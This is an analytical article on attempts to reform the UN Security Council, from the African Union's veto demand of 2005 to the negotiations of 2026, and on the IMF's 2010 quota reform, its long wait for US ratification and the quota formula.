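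The African leaders reaffirmed the demand for the veto. According to DW's *Africans Reject G4's UN Reform Plan* (2005), diplomats identified nine states that would not give it up: Algeria, Burkina Faso, Egypt, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Sudan, Uganda and Zambia. Zimbabwe's ambassador said Africa wanted not just to join the Council but "to get in and be effective". The leaders appointed a committee of ten to win support for the African position.

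Because the AU decided by consensus, nine of its 53 governments were able to stop a compromise that its chairman had accepted. Their nine votes alone could not have stopped it in the General Assembly. If the other 44 had all voted for the joint draft, the G4 would have had more African votes than Indian officials were counting on. Those officials had hoped the consensus would break down and states would vote as they liked, which the Charter allowed. But once the summit had reaffirmed the common position, any African government that voted for the G4 would have had to break with it openly.

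Africa gave up a lot by refusing the London terms, under which it would have had two permanent seats, four elected seats and a turn in a fifth, instead of its three elected seats. But most African governments could not expect to hold one of the permanent seats, so for them the immediate result would have been higher status for two other African states. Obasanjo's remark suggests that he suspected some of his colleagues of using the veto demand to prevent any enlargement. The public statements don't show whether he was right, and a government could sincerely hold the principle and also be glad that it kept a rival out.

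Dawn reported that India expressed regret and that the G4 still hoped for a vote between 22 August and 14 September, but the G4 never called one. World leaders at the September summit endorsed "early reform" of the Council without saying what it should be. At the end of October, another AU summit reaffirmed the same position in the *AU Decision on the Reform of the UN System* (2005). The AU knew that the existing permanent members would not accept the position, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Africa maintains a stubborn stance* (2005), and observers disagreed about whether the AU was being stubborn or shrewd.

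### Would the permanent members have ratified?

The G4's plan failed because it did not have the 128 votes it needed in the Assembly, so it never reached the permanent members for ratification. The G4 thought that the permanent members would ratify the plan if the Assembly adopted it. Germany's delegate reminded the Assembly that some permanent members had opposed enlargement in 1963 and then ratified it, and Machimura called it "unthinkable" that they would refuse to ratify a plan supported by two thirds of the members.

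The behaviour of China and the United States gives this view some support. Each could have let the Assembly vote and then quietly declined to ratify, but both lobbied to deny the G4 a majority, evidently because they expected a late refusal to be embarrassing. Wang said he hoped the G4's plan would not reach ratification, its fourth stage. If China had refused to ratify, it would have denied Africa two permanent seats as well as keeping Japan out, and it had just told the Assembly that it firmly supported more African representation.

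The 1965 enlargement is still a weak precedent, because none of the seats added then gave a lasting advantage to a particular rival. In 2005 China would have had to consent to a permanent seat for Japan. The American government had criticised the proposed enlargement and would have needed two thirds of the Senate to approve it. Tahir-Kheli had already warned that senators would ask whether it made the Council less effective. Embarrassment might have worn down one reluctant government over several years, but the G4 needed it to work on both China and the United States, and on Russia if the Russians still thought the Council too large.

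China also had a chance to stop Japan before ratification. In the secret ballot for the six permanent seats, 64 states could have kept any candidate out by not voting for it. The Assembly might then have chosen India and another Asian country, and China could have ratified a reform that gave Japan no permanent seat.

A plan with the African veto would have been much less likely to succeed. The Russian delegate called any dilution of the status of the five permanent members, including their veto, "categorically unacceptable". Britain thought that more vetoes would harm the UN, and the United States also opposed them. Even if the AU's draft had won a two-thirds majority, permanent members would almost certainly have refused to ratify it. By holding out for the veto, the African states withheld their votes from the version that had some chance of ratification.

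The Uniting for Consensus draft was the easiest for the permanent members to accept because, like the 1965 amendment, it created no new permanent seats. But the 27 sponsors of the G4 draft and the 53 African states all wanted such seats, and their 80 votes in the General Assembly were 16 more than they needed to block it.

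## Security Council negotiations from 2009 to 2026

After the three drafts of 2005 lapsed without a vote, the General Assembly began yearly negotiations on Security Council reform in 2009. The talks have never produced a text that governments could amend or vote on. Governments argue about how to negotiate almost as much as about who should have a seat, and the Council still has 15 members.

### How a year of negotiations works

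The Assembly set up the Intergovernmental Negotiations (IGN) with decision 62/557 of September 2008. It told members to start by 28 February 2009, to work from governments' proposals, and to seek a solution with "the widest possible political acceptance", but did not specify how many states that meant.

The decision divides the subject into five clusters of issues:

- the categories of membership
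- the veto
- regional representation
- the size of an enlarged Council and its working methods
- the Council's relationship with the Assembly

Each session, the president of the Assembly appoints two ambassadors to co-chair the negotiations. For the 80th session, which began in September 2025, they were Tareq AlBanai of Kuwait and Lise Gregoire-van Haaren of the Netherlands. They held six rounds of talks between January and June 2026. In most rounds, governments read prepared statements on a public webcast and then talked in private.

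Towards the end of the session, the co-chairs circulate an "elements paper", which lists where they think governments agree and disagree. Governments dispute the wording, the co-chairs revise it, and the Assembly decides to continue the negotiations at its next session, a decision diplomats call the rollover. The United Nations lists 17 such decisions between 2009 and 2025.

The IGN meets informally, so all 193 members can attend but cannot adopt anything there. To enlarge the Council, some of them would still have to put a draft resolution before the Assembly, as the G4 did in 2005. The closest the IGN has come to a draft is a "framework document" from July 2015, which sets out governments' positions and proposals. India wants the co-chairs to update it and use it as the negotiating text, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal"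 Veto Fixes*.

### What governments promised in 2024

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration with three "actions" on the Security Council. In action 39, governments promised to make the Council more representative by redressing the "historical injustice against Africa" as a priority and improving the representation of Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. In action 40 they promised to strengthen their efforts in the IGN "without delay", and in action 41 to improve the Council's response to threats and its relationship with the Assembly.

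The UN Secretary-General called the Pact's language on Council reform the strongest in a generation, but the Pact does not specify a number of seats, any new permanent members or a deadline.

The Pact's most practical idea is a "consolidated model", a single document based on points of agreement and the models that governments have submitted. Governments soon disagreed about whether the Pact required one. In a draft elements paper of June 2025 (United Nations, 2025), AlBanai wrote that the Pact gave the IGN "a mandate" to develop the model. The final version two weeks later stated only that the Pact's actions "encourage" the model's development.

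### The groups and their models

Governments mostly debated principles until the 2022–23 session, when they began to submit detailed models. The table compares four of the models, including one from the co-chairs.

| Plan | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto for the new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 6 | 4 or 5 | Not used until members decide the matter at a 15-year review |
| African model (African seats only) | 2 | 2 | Yes, as long as the veto exists |
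| Uniting for Consensus | 0 | 12 | No |
| Co-chairs' fixed regional seats | 0 | 6 or 7, with long terms | Yes |

The G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) has kept most of its 2005 plan. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, presented the current version in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *G4 seeks equal responsibilities, duties for new UNSC permanent members*. The plan would give the Council 25 or 26 members, 11 of them permanent. The G4 says new permanent members should in principle have the same responsibilities and obligations as the present five, but it offers not to use the veto until members decide on the matter at the review.

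This is a real concession by India, which holds that every permanent member should have the veto for as long as the veto exists. The concession also favours the present five permanent members if the review ends in disagreement, because any state that wanted to keep the veto from the new members would only have to prevent a decision. The 15 years could then become much longer.

The African model turns the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005 into a formal proposal. The African Union's Committee of Ten heads of state endorsed it in February 2026, and the co-chairs circulated it in April. Africa would gain two permanent seats with the veto and two more elected seats, for a total of five elected seats. Other governments had waited years for the model, but its central demand had already divided the G4 from the African Union in 2005. Egypt's delegate called it "the one and only path" to redressing the injustice,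 according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatically generated record of the IGN meeting of 15 June.

Uniting for Consensus still rejects any new permanent seat for an individual state. It wants longer terms and the right to stand for immediate re-election. The United Nations' *General Assembly Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform* records that in 2022 Italy proposed nine long-term seats for the regional groups to share, plus two ordinary two-year seats, one for Eastern Europe and one for small states. Uniting for Consensus now wants a Council of 27 members, according to The Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*.

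The group argues that only regular elections make a member answerable to the rest of the UN. In October 2026 a Pakistani diplomat, Gul Qaiser Sarwani, told the Assembly that more permanent members and more vetoes would preserve historical privileges and create new centres of power. Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026) also reports his view that more elected members, with a new threshold for decisions, could act as a check on the veto.

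India replies that adding elected members would not reduce the power of the five permanent members. That is true of their veto, but the G4 plan would not remove any existing veto either. It would give six more states a permanent voice in Council negotiations, which would mainly benefit those six.

Two other groups overlap with these. L.69, a group of developing countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, wants more seats of both kinds. CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, wants this too, along with an elected seat that would rotate among small island states from different regions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Expresses Dismay at Security Council Failure to Maintain Peace* records a reason Singapore's delegate gave for such a seat in 2024, that 61 UN members had never served on the Council and more than 50 of them were small states.

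Liechtenstein has suggested a way to bring the two sides closer. The Charter bars elected members from immediate re-election. Liechtenstein would lift this ban for a new class of long-term seats, so a country could stay as long as it kept winning elections. A large country could in practice hold a seat permanently, though other member states could still vote it out.

### Regional seats with a veto

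The co-chairs went further in January 2026 with a plan for "fixed regional seats", which they first described orally. AlBanai (2026) set out the plan in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* at a meeting in Addis Ababa in March.

The plan would add six or seven seats, each belonging to a region, and limit the Council to about 22 members. The General Assembly would elect a state to each new seat for a term longer than the current two years, with up to two re-elections. The elected states would have the same privileges as the five permanent members, including the veto. A review clause would let members periodically assess how the new structure was working.

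AlBanai presented this as a compromise between governments that want new permanent seats and those that want only elected ones. The region would keep the seat permanently, but the state holding it could change. The Charter has always limited the veto to states with permanent seats, and this proposal would separate the two.

A new member might use its veto more carefully because it would need the Assembly's votes to be re-elected. It would have less reason to do so in its third term, when it could not run again. The plan would also give vetoes to seven new seats, so any one of 12 governments could block a resolution, compared with any one of five today.

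The G4 objected that the plan would create no permanent seats for states, and Brazil's delegate added that it would give the veto to non-permanent members. Pakistan's delegate appreciated the attempt at a compromise but called expansion of the veto "neither desirable nor feasible". Egypt's delegate feared that the idea would become hard to control once it was in an elements paper. Spain, Poland, Thailand and Malaysia were more interested, and several governments asked for written details.

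Neither side accepted the plan, which would have required the G4 countries to give up a guaranteed place and Uniting for Consensus to accept more vetoes. The plan would also make it harder for the present permanent members to pass resolutions, and they would have to ratify it.

### A text first, or agreement first

The G4, L.69, and the Nordic and Benelux countries want negotiations to begin with a text. L.69 explained in June 2026 how a consolidated model could lead to one. The co-chairs would write the agreed points as common language and the disputed ones as alternatives, with each group named beside its position. Governments would then bargain over the document line by line. L.69 argued that governments had nothing to trade or amend without it.

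Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Arab Group want agreement on the main principles first. Pakistan's delegate said that convergence must lead to consolidation, and that "it cannot be the other way around". The co-chairs leaned towards this view in their June 2026 paper, where they wrote that governments would have to bridge their "mutually exclusive positions" before they could make progress towards a consolidated model. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the Nordic countries, asked why governments could not bridge those positions by working on the model.

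Under the Charter, the Assembly can adopt an amendment even if 64 states oppose it. But if everyone must agree before anyone drafts a text, a much smaller group can keep the question from reaching a vote, without having to defend its position in a roll call or persuade any other government to join it.

Another rule has a similar effect. The co-chairs list "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" as a point of general agreement, because the five clusters depend on one another. Governments broadly agree that the Council needs more elected seats, but under this rule those seats must wait until the veto is settled. The rule also protects the G4 and the African Group, which fear that the Assembly would lose interest in permanent seats once it had added elected ones. India, a member of the G4, nevertheless warned that the rule must not be used to block progress.

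No IGN rule stops the G4 from taking a draft straight to the Assembly, but the G4 would still struggle to win the vote. The African Group and Uniting for Consensus now have 66 votes between them, one more than they need to defeat an amendment. The African Group agrees with the G4 that the Council should have more permanent members, but sides with Uniting for Consensus on procedure. It will negotiate on a text only once members have reached consensus on all five clusters and on a framework that addresses the injustice to Africa.

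The African Group's caution probably comes from its demand for the veto. In a negotiating text, the veto would be one of several options, and other governments might offer Africa the seats without it. Some African governments are less cautious. South Africa, which also belongs to L.69, told the June meeting that text-based negotiations were urgent, and Namibia asked for them too.

Supporters of an early text can fairly cite 1963, when African states insisted on a vote first and the permanent members ratified the amendment later, but it added only elected seats. A text with new permanent seats might pass the Assembly over the objections of Italy, Pakistan and others, then fail because one permanent member shared those objections and did not ratify it. This risk is the best reason for seeking wide agreement first, but it doesn't justify requiring agreement before governments can compare their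 positions in one document.

### India's objections to the June 2026 paper

The co-chairs circulated their revised elements paper on 10 June 2026, and Harish criticised it five days later. Jayaraman (2026), in *India Criticizes UN Security Council Reform Paper, Calls for Text-Based Negotiations*, reported that Harish's main complaint was that the co-chairs had not defined "convergence". He thought it should mean the majority view. The co-chairs had written that "a significant number of delegations" wanted more seats in both categories, but had listed this as a point of disagreement.

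The G4 said that more than 110 states, well over half the UN's members, had explicitly supported both kinds of seat during the session, and offered to discuss the count. Italy, speaking for Uniting for Consensus, replied that many states had not given a view and that some belonged to several groups, so totals for the groups could mislead. It added that some of these supporters wanted seats for individual countries, some wanted seats for a region, and some wanted new permanent members without a veto.

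India has a good case that the co-chairs should report a majority as a majority. But 110 votes would be too few to amend the Charter, and countries that want new permanent members do not necessarily support the G4's plan. Many African states that support both kinds of seat would object to a 15-year wait for the veto.

Decision 62/557 calls for proposals by member states and doesn't mention compromises from the co-chairs. In normal UN practice, co-chairs would offer compromises only after governments had a text. Harish also objected to the fixed regional seats. He argued that the plan confused the veto with permanence, that it would not really represent regions because each state would serve in its national capacity, and that it would weaken the case for a seat for small island states.

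The co-chairs had proposed further discussion of the meaning of "permanent", but he saw no need for it because Article 23 of the Charter already distinguishes permanent from non-permanent members. Finally, he complained that they had listed more two-year seats as a point of agreement without the conditions that many governments attach. India regards a reform that adds only two-year seats as "bordering on failure". He asked for a text with milestones and a timetable.

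### What the permanent members want

France, Britain, Russia and China all spoke at the same June meeting. France was the most specific, supporting permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan and two for Africa, in a Council of 25. It also called for a draft resolution, saying governments should stop inventing new positions and start building a compromise.

Britain supports more permanent and non-permanent seats, including permanent African representation, and wants to move towards text-based negotiations. In 2022 it also named the G4 countries as future permanent members and suggested a Council with membership in the mid-twenties. In June 2026 it did not name the G4 again, but it gave no sign of having changed its position.

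Russia said that none of the models was promising enough to be the basis for a package. It wants more seats for developing countries, regards the Western group as over-represented, and opposes another seat for Eastern Europe because most states there follow NATO and the EU. In September 2026 it also rejected permanent seats for Germany and Japan. A G4 plan that gave seats to all four of its sponsors would therefore fail at ratification unless Russia changed its position.

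China said that governments had reached consensus only on adding elected seats and that other ideas needed further discussion. It opposes more seats for "Western developed countries" and says that a growing number of states are open to regional and rotating seats. It also opposes any "artificial timetable" and warned against writing a consolidated model hastily. As in 2005, China's position would keep a G4 plan from reaching a vote.

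In September 2024, under President Biden, the United States announced support for two permanent African seats without a veto. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary on the intergovernmental negotiations* records no US statement on 15 June 2026 or at the session's last meeting the next day. It remains uncertain whether the Trump administration stands by the offer.

Two permanent African seats without a veto would probably meet the least resistance from the five permanent members. France and Britain support permanent African seats, and the United States supported them in 2024. China and Russia say that reform should favour developing countries, but neither committed to permanent African seats in June. But the African Group still insists that members either abolish the veto or extend it to new permanent members, and Russia said in June that even the veto's main opponents now regard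 abolition as unrealistic.

France and Britain prefer voluntary restraint in using the veto. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to suspend it in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes, and France says 118 states support the proposal. Russia accepts only individual voluntary commitments, and China wants any restriction handled cautiously.

The Assembly has made a smaller change without amending the Charter. Since April 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and by late October 2026 it had held 21 of these meetings. Harish noted that permanent members used the veto 18 times between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four times in the previous two years. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza brought more divisive resolutions to the Council in that period, so the increase doesn't prove that the debates had no effect. But permanent members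 are evidently often willing to use the veto even when a critical debate will follow.

### The end of the 80th session

The session ended without the consolidated model the Nordic countries had hoped for. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly agreed, without a vote, to continue the IGN at its 81st session. India joined the consensus but then criticised it. Harish compared the talks to a soul that passes through many births before reaching liberation. He said the IGN had been through 17 cycles with "no liberation in sight", according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*.

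The rollover suits governments on both sides in the short term. Supporters of new permanent seats can maintain their claims without risking a defeat like the one they feared in 2005, and opponents can support reform in general without accepting any particular plan. If governments reach no agreement, the Council keeps its present members and vetoes, so the five permanent members lose nothing under the Charter when reform is delayed.

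India has meanwhile continued to seek a seat under the existing rules. In July it launched its campaign for an elected seat in 2028–29, and it will run against Tajikistan in the June 2027 election.

The new president of the Assembly, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, opened the high-level meeting in September 2026 by saying that Africa "needs to be at the table, not on the menu". His spokesperson said that he intended to lead the Assembly in the reform process and follow the wishes of its members. IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026) reports that, when asked whether he would act to speed it up, she said that he emphasised the need for action in all his priorities, and she declined to add more. On 26 October Pakistan told the Assembly that Uniting for Consensus still opposed any new individual permanent member, and the Assembly had not decided to enlarge the Council.

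## The IMF quota reform agreed in 2010 and in force in 2016

The IMF's Board of Governors approved new voting shares in December 2010, while governments were arguing about how to negotiate over the Security Council. IMF members aimed to bring the shares into force by October 2012, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US government needed authorisation from Congress, which took five years to give it.

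### Who gained and who lost

The members agreed to double the Fund's total quotas to about 476.8 billion special drawing rights (SDR), then worth $734 billion. They also agreed to elect every director on the Executive Board, where the five largest members had until then appointed their own. The advanced European countries would give up two of the board's 24 seats. The IMF (2010) announced that governors with 95.32% of the votes, including the American governor, supported the package.

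The members raised some quotas much more than others, because doubling every quota would have left the shares unchanged. The table gives six members' shares, taken from the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010). The "before" columns include a smaller reform agreed in 2008, which took effect in March 2011.

| Member | Quota share before | Quota share after | Voting share before | Voting share after |
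|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.67% | 17.41% | 16.73% | 16.48% |
| China | 4.00% | 6.39% | 3.81% | 6.07% |
| India | 2.44% | 2.75% | 2.34% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 1.78% | 2.32% | 1.71% | 2.22% |
| Germany | 6.11% | 5.59% | 5.80% | 5.31% |
| Lesotho | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.043% | 0.043% |

No member's quota fell. Germany's rose by about 83%, but its share fell because total quotas doubled. China's quota more than tripled, which moved it from sixth place to third. India and Brazil entered the ten largest members, and Canada and Saudi Arabia dropped out, according to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*.

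The IMF accurately described the reform as a shift of more than six percentage points of quota share to under-represented members, but some of those members were rich countries, such as Spain. Emerging and developing countries as a group gained only 2.8 points of quota share and 2.6 points of the vote, because much of what China, Brazil and others gained came from other countries in the group. Saudi Arabia's quota share fell from 2.93% to 2.10%, and the shares of Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Venezuela also fell.

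Africa's share of the vote fell from 6.2% to 5.6%. Lesotho kept its share because the members had agreed to protect the poorest countries. Lesotho's voting share is nearly three times its quota share because every member receives the same number of basic votes.

The promise about European seats had a weaker legal basis than the rest of the reform, because the governors only took note of it in their resolution, the IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas and Reform of the Executive Board* (2010). Countries choose whom to share a director with, so the Europeans could act without waiting for any legislature. Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*. Austria took over Belgium's vacated seat and reportedly planned to rotate it with Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

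### Why the quotas had to wait for an amendment

Each member had to consent in writing to its own quota increase and pay for it. But no increase could take effect until the members had met three conditions:

1. Members with at least 70% of all quotas had consented to their increases.
2. An amendment to the Articles agreed in 2008 had come into force.
3. The new amendment for an all-elected Board had come into force, which required three fifths of the members (113 of 188), with 85% of the votes, to accept it.

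The 2008 amendment came into force in March 2011. The other members held more than 80% of quotas, so they could reach the required 70% without the United States. But the United States could block the Board amendment, as it can any change to the Articles. The new quotas therefore depended on American ratification only because the members had tied them to the Board amendment.

The amendment itself mattered little to the United States, which would elect its director instead of appointing one but would still have a seat to itself. Paulo Nogueira Batista, then an IMF director, and Hector Torres, a former one, argued in the World Economic Forum's *How to reform the IMF now* (2015) that the members had never needed to link the two reforms.

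The link did protect the United States, whether or not the negotiators intended this. Suppose the quota increases had needed only the 70%, and every member except the United States had paid for its increase. The United States would have kept its old quota of about SDR 42 billion in a total of about SDR 436 billion. Its voting share would have fallen to roughly 9%, well below the 15% it needs for a veto. Under the link, no other member's share could rise until the United States had accepted the amendment, so Congress could delay without reducing the US voting share.

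Other countries were also slow at first. By 12 June 2012, four months before the target, 107 members with 66.84% of quotas had consented to their increases, but only 80 members with 55.06% of the votes had accepted the amendment. "Time is running out," IMF staff wrote in a progress report (IMF, 2012). If the United States had accepted it that day, the total would have reached only about 72% of the votes.

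The IMF reported that by 14 December 2012, 145 members with 77.1% of quotas had consented to their increases, and 129 members with 70.2% of the votes had accepted the amendment. Adding the American votes would have raised the share of votes to about 87%, enough to complete the reform. From that date at the latest, the United States was the only country that could complete the reform by itself, and it took more than three years to decide.

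### The attempts of 2013 and 2014

Under US law, the administration needs authorisation from Congress to consent to a change in the American quota or accept an amendment to the IMF's Articles. The Obama administration asked Congress for several years to introduce the legislation, but did not include it in a formal budget request until the one for fiscal year 2014, which began in October 2013, a year after the target date. The administration therefore caused some of the delay, although Congress might not have acted on an earlier request either.

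The administration's request would leave the total US commitment to the Fund unchanged. The United States had promised about $65 billion through its quota and about $106 billion through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of credit lines from 38 members. The reform would move about $63 billion from the NAB to the quota. Congress might still have to set aside money for the transfer, depending on how its budget office assessed the risk. In 2009 the office had estimated that new commitments of about $108 billion would cost $5 billion.

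Congress left the 2013 request out of the January 2014 spending package. Republican leaders responsible for the IMF had been ready to include it in return for concessions from the White House, according to analysts quoted by The Washington Times (2014). When the White House offered none, the leaders pointed to conservative populists who still opposed the IMF, some of whom did not want to give it more money or authority.

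Senate supporters tried again that spring by adding the reform to a Ukraine aid bill. The reform was plausibly relevant, since the IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, but the Senate had to remove it before the bill could pass. The spending law for fiscal year 2015 also left it out.

Opponents said the Fund already had enough to lend. By early 2015 it had about $328 billion in quotas and could borrow another $510 billion through the NAB and $418 billion through separate loans from member governments. Supporters replied that loans were slower to use and might not last, and that a fund where votes follow quotas should not depend mainly on loans. Batista and Torres noted that members had to reaffirm these loans every six months.

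Some opponents were lawmakers who objected to IMF loans during the eurozone debt crisis because they thought Europe was rich enough to solve its own problems. They had introduced bills to withdraw the commitments of 2009.

The debate was also about control. The IMF can activate the NAB only if participants with 85% of its commitments agree, which gives the United States a veto, but the Executive Board can lend quota money by simple majority. By moving $63 billion from the NAB into its quota, the United States would give up some real control over how the IMF used that money, although the Congressional Research Service noted that the United States had never lost money on its quota.

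Some Republicans feared that the reform would give too much influence to countries that do not share American interests, the International Business Times reported in *US Congress Set To Approve Long-Delayed IMF Reforms*. They doubted that emerging economies supported the existing institutions' norms, especially on free markets. Supporters of the reform thought those countries would be less likely to back the institutions if they remained under-represented.

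### Plans to go ahead without Congress

In October 2014 the members agreed to consider other options if the reform was not complete by the end of the year. When Congress left the reform out of the 2015 spending law, the IMF's managing director, Christine Lagarde, asked her staff for plans that would need no American legislation. In February 2015 the governors asked the Executive Board to prepare interim steps for them to agree on by 30 June, according to the IMF's *Interim Steps on Quota and Governance Reform* (2015).

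One plan was to separate the new quotas from the amendment, so that countries ready to pay could take up their quotas at once. Batista and Torres explained that the governors could do this with 85% of the votes, which would require the US administration's vote but not an act of Congress.

The obstacle was that the United States would fall below 15% of the votes, and so lose its veto, until Congress approved the American quota increase. Batista and Torres suggested that in the meantime the governors promise not to consider any decision requiring an 85% majority without American consent. They thought this would also encourage Congress to act, because only Congress could restore the formal veto.

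The plan would probably have worked if the United States had agreed to it, but the administration had little reason to. The administration would have traded a veto written into the Articles for a political promise, and Congress would have blamed it for doing so. The Congressional Research Service thought any administration was extremely unlikely to agree.

The other plan was to give extra quotas only to a few of the most under-represented countries. This was more realistic, and most experts expected members to choose it. Rakesh Mohan, the director for India and three of its neighbours, said in September 2015 that colleagues were becoming more open to it, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015). He mentioned China and India as candidates for the extra quotas.

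Small quota increases would have left the American veto intact. China could have reached its planned share of 6.39% with about SDR 6 billion of new quota, and the United States would still have had about 16.3% of the votes. But if China and India had received their full planned quotas and no other member's quota had changed, the American share would have dropped to just under 15%, too little for a veto. Increases small enough to preserve the veto could have corrected some of the worst mismatches, but would not have come close to doubling the Fund's quotas.

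These increases also required 85% of the votes, so the US administration could have vetoed any plan to bypass its own legislature. The administration was still asking Congress for the full reform, and the other members had not agreed on an alternative. In June 2015 the Executive Board reported that it needed more time to build a consensus, and again urged the United States to ratify. The IMF (2015) announced that if the United States had not ratified by 15 September, the Board would consider by the end of that month which interim solution to pursue, and would finish its work by mid-December. Congress passed the original reform on 18 December, so the members no longer needed an interim solution.

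### The deal of December 2015

Congress finally passed the reform as part of a $1.14 trillion spending package that ran to 2,009 pages. The package also lifted the ban on exporting American oil and tightened visa rules, according to DW's *US budget approved* (2015). On 18 December the House approved the package by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33.

These votes do not measure support for the IMF reform. According to USGLC (2015), a coalition that lobbies for diplomacy and aid spending, 95 House Republicans voted against the package, mainly because it raised spending and did not restrict the admission of Syrian refugees. Many members who voted for the package probably had no strong opinion on IMF quotas.

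Republican negotiators obtained concessions on the Fund. MercoPress (2015) reported that the administration would have to give Congress at least seven days' notice before the Executive Board voted on a loan above the normal limits. The law also called for a study of whether countries should provide collateral for such loans.

The most important concession was over a rule that had helped Greece. Before 2010 a country could borrow above the limits only if it met certain criteria, mainly that it could sustain its debts. In 2010 the Fund allowed an exemption when a crisis threatened to spread to other countries. The Center for Global Development explained that Congress was in effect requiring the US Treasury to get this "systemic exemption" removed. A senior Republican aide told reporters that the conditions, especially the push to end the exemption, had been crucial in overcoming conservative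 objections.

In a letter on the day of the vote, President Obama designated the money as emergency funding so that it would not count against legal spending limits (The White House, 2016). The Board amendment came into force on 26 January 2016 (*IMF Members' Quotas and Voting Power, and IMF Board of Governors*), and members could then pay for their new quotas. The Executive Board also approved changes to the rules for large loans that month.

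The reform came into force five years, one month and 11 days after the governors' vote closed on 15 December 2010, a delay people often round to six years. This was about three years and three months after the target of October 2012, but only 39 days after Congress acted.

The new quota shares were out of date by the time they took effect in 2016. China's share rose to 6.39%, but the country had produced 12.7% of world output in 2013. The Executive Board had also postponed work on the next quota review while it waited for the US Congress to approve the 2010 reform. The Bretton Woods Project noted that emerging and developing countries had provided most of the interim increase in the Fund's money, but those loans brought them no extra votes. Some of them also founded rival lenders during this period.

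### Why the United States held up a reform that preserved its veto

The United States gave up a quarter of a percentage point of the vote and kept its veto over every decision it could block before. Germany lost twice as many percentage points, and Belgium lost 30% of its voting share. Yet both had consented to their new quotas and accepted the amendment by June 2012, as had France and Britain. If governments resist reform because they fear losing votes, the countries that stood to lose more should have resisted harder.

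Those four countries together had 16.2% of the votes, enough to hold up the whole reform by withholding acceptance of the amendment, but they did not do so. Refusing only its own quota increase would have made no sense for any of them. Germany, for example, would have kept its old quota in a Fund of nearly twice the size, and its quota share would have fallen to about 3% instead of 5.6%.

The concessions that Republicans obtained also suggest that votes in the Fund were not their main concern. Congress asked for more information about large loans and stricter conditions on them, not for a larger American share or a smaller Chinese one, and the Fund's members never reopened the shares agreed in 2010. Republican leaders could bargain over the reform because the administration badly wanted it and the United States lost no voting power in the Fund by waiting.

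Concern about power played some part. China's voting share rose by almost 2.3 percentage points, and some Republicans clearly disliked the prospect of countries like China gaining influence. Losing control over the NAB money also meant losing power, though over spending rather than over the Fund's rules. The new conditions on large loans partly made up for that loss.

The US executive branch had wanted the reform from the start and had used its voting power to get it. The Articles provide for an Executive Board of 20 directors, and having more requires 85% of the members' votes. In August 2010 the United States used this rule to put pressure on the Europeans, according to the Inter Press Service's *IMF Criticised for 'Fancy Footwork' over Real Reforms* (2010). If it withheld its votes, the Board would shrink from 24 seats to 20, and the Europeans held more seats than anyone else. The veto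 was useful for forcing change because the Board would shrink by default, and the Europeans would have lost more from that than from negotiating.

The reform did not take this power away in law, although the Inter Press Service thought it would do so by fixing the Board at 24 seats. The amendment still provides for 20 directors and requires 85% of the votes to change the number. The members only committed to keeping 24, so the United States could use the same threat again if it were willing to break that commitment.

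The American administration supported the 2010 reform, which left the US veto intact. The Congressional Research Service did not expect any administration to accept a reform that removed the veto, even temporarily. The delay in Congress is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would ever agree to let its voting share fall below 15%. The other members did not ask it to do so in 2010, and they could not have adopted such a reform without its votes.

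## IMF quota reviews since 2016

IMF voting shares have barely changed since the reform agreed in 2010 took effect in 2016. The Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years. Members ended the 15th review in 2020 without an increase. They ended the 16th in 2023 by agreeing to raise every quota by 50%, which leaves relative shares unchanged. Members had agreed on a realignment in 2010, which the United States took five years to ratify, but they could not agree on one in either of the later reviews.

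Members have a formula for what each country's share should be, but they use it only as a starting point for bargaining. Much of the current disagreement is about how to change the formula.

### How the formula works

IMF staff calculate a quota share for each member from four variables, each measured as a percentage of the total for all members:

- GDP (50%) is average output over three years, valued 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries.
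- Openness (30%) is the sum of a country's payments and receipts for trade, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- Variability (15%) is the size of the swings in its receipts and capital flows over 13 years.
- Reserves (5%) are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets.

The staff add up the weighted figures, raise the sum to the power of 0.95, and rescale the results so that all members' shares total 100%:

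calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The exponent is called the compression factor because it narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted sum is 160 times another's, its calculated share is about 124 times as large.

### The origins of the formula

The US government wrote the first quota formula to produce a result it had already chosen. Raymond Mikesell, a US Treasury economist, recalled in a memoir that his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula in 1943. White wanted it to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. Mikesell tried different weights for national income, reserves and trade until he had roughly this ranking. The quotas agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 kept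 the same order, with $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union and $550 million for China.

Members have used a formula as a guide ever since and have modified it only three times, according to a note by Brazil's G20 presidency. The present version dates from 2008, when members agreed that a formula should be simple and transparent, fit the different purposes of quotas, use good data, and give results that are "broadly acceptable to the membership". Under the last requirement, members can reject a formula because they dislike its results, as White might have done.

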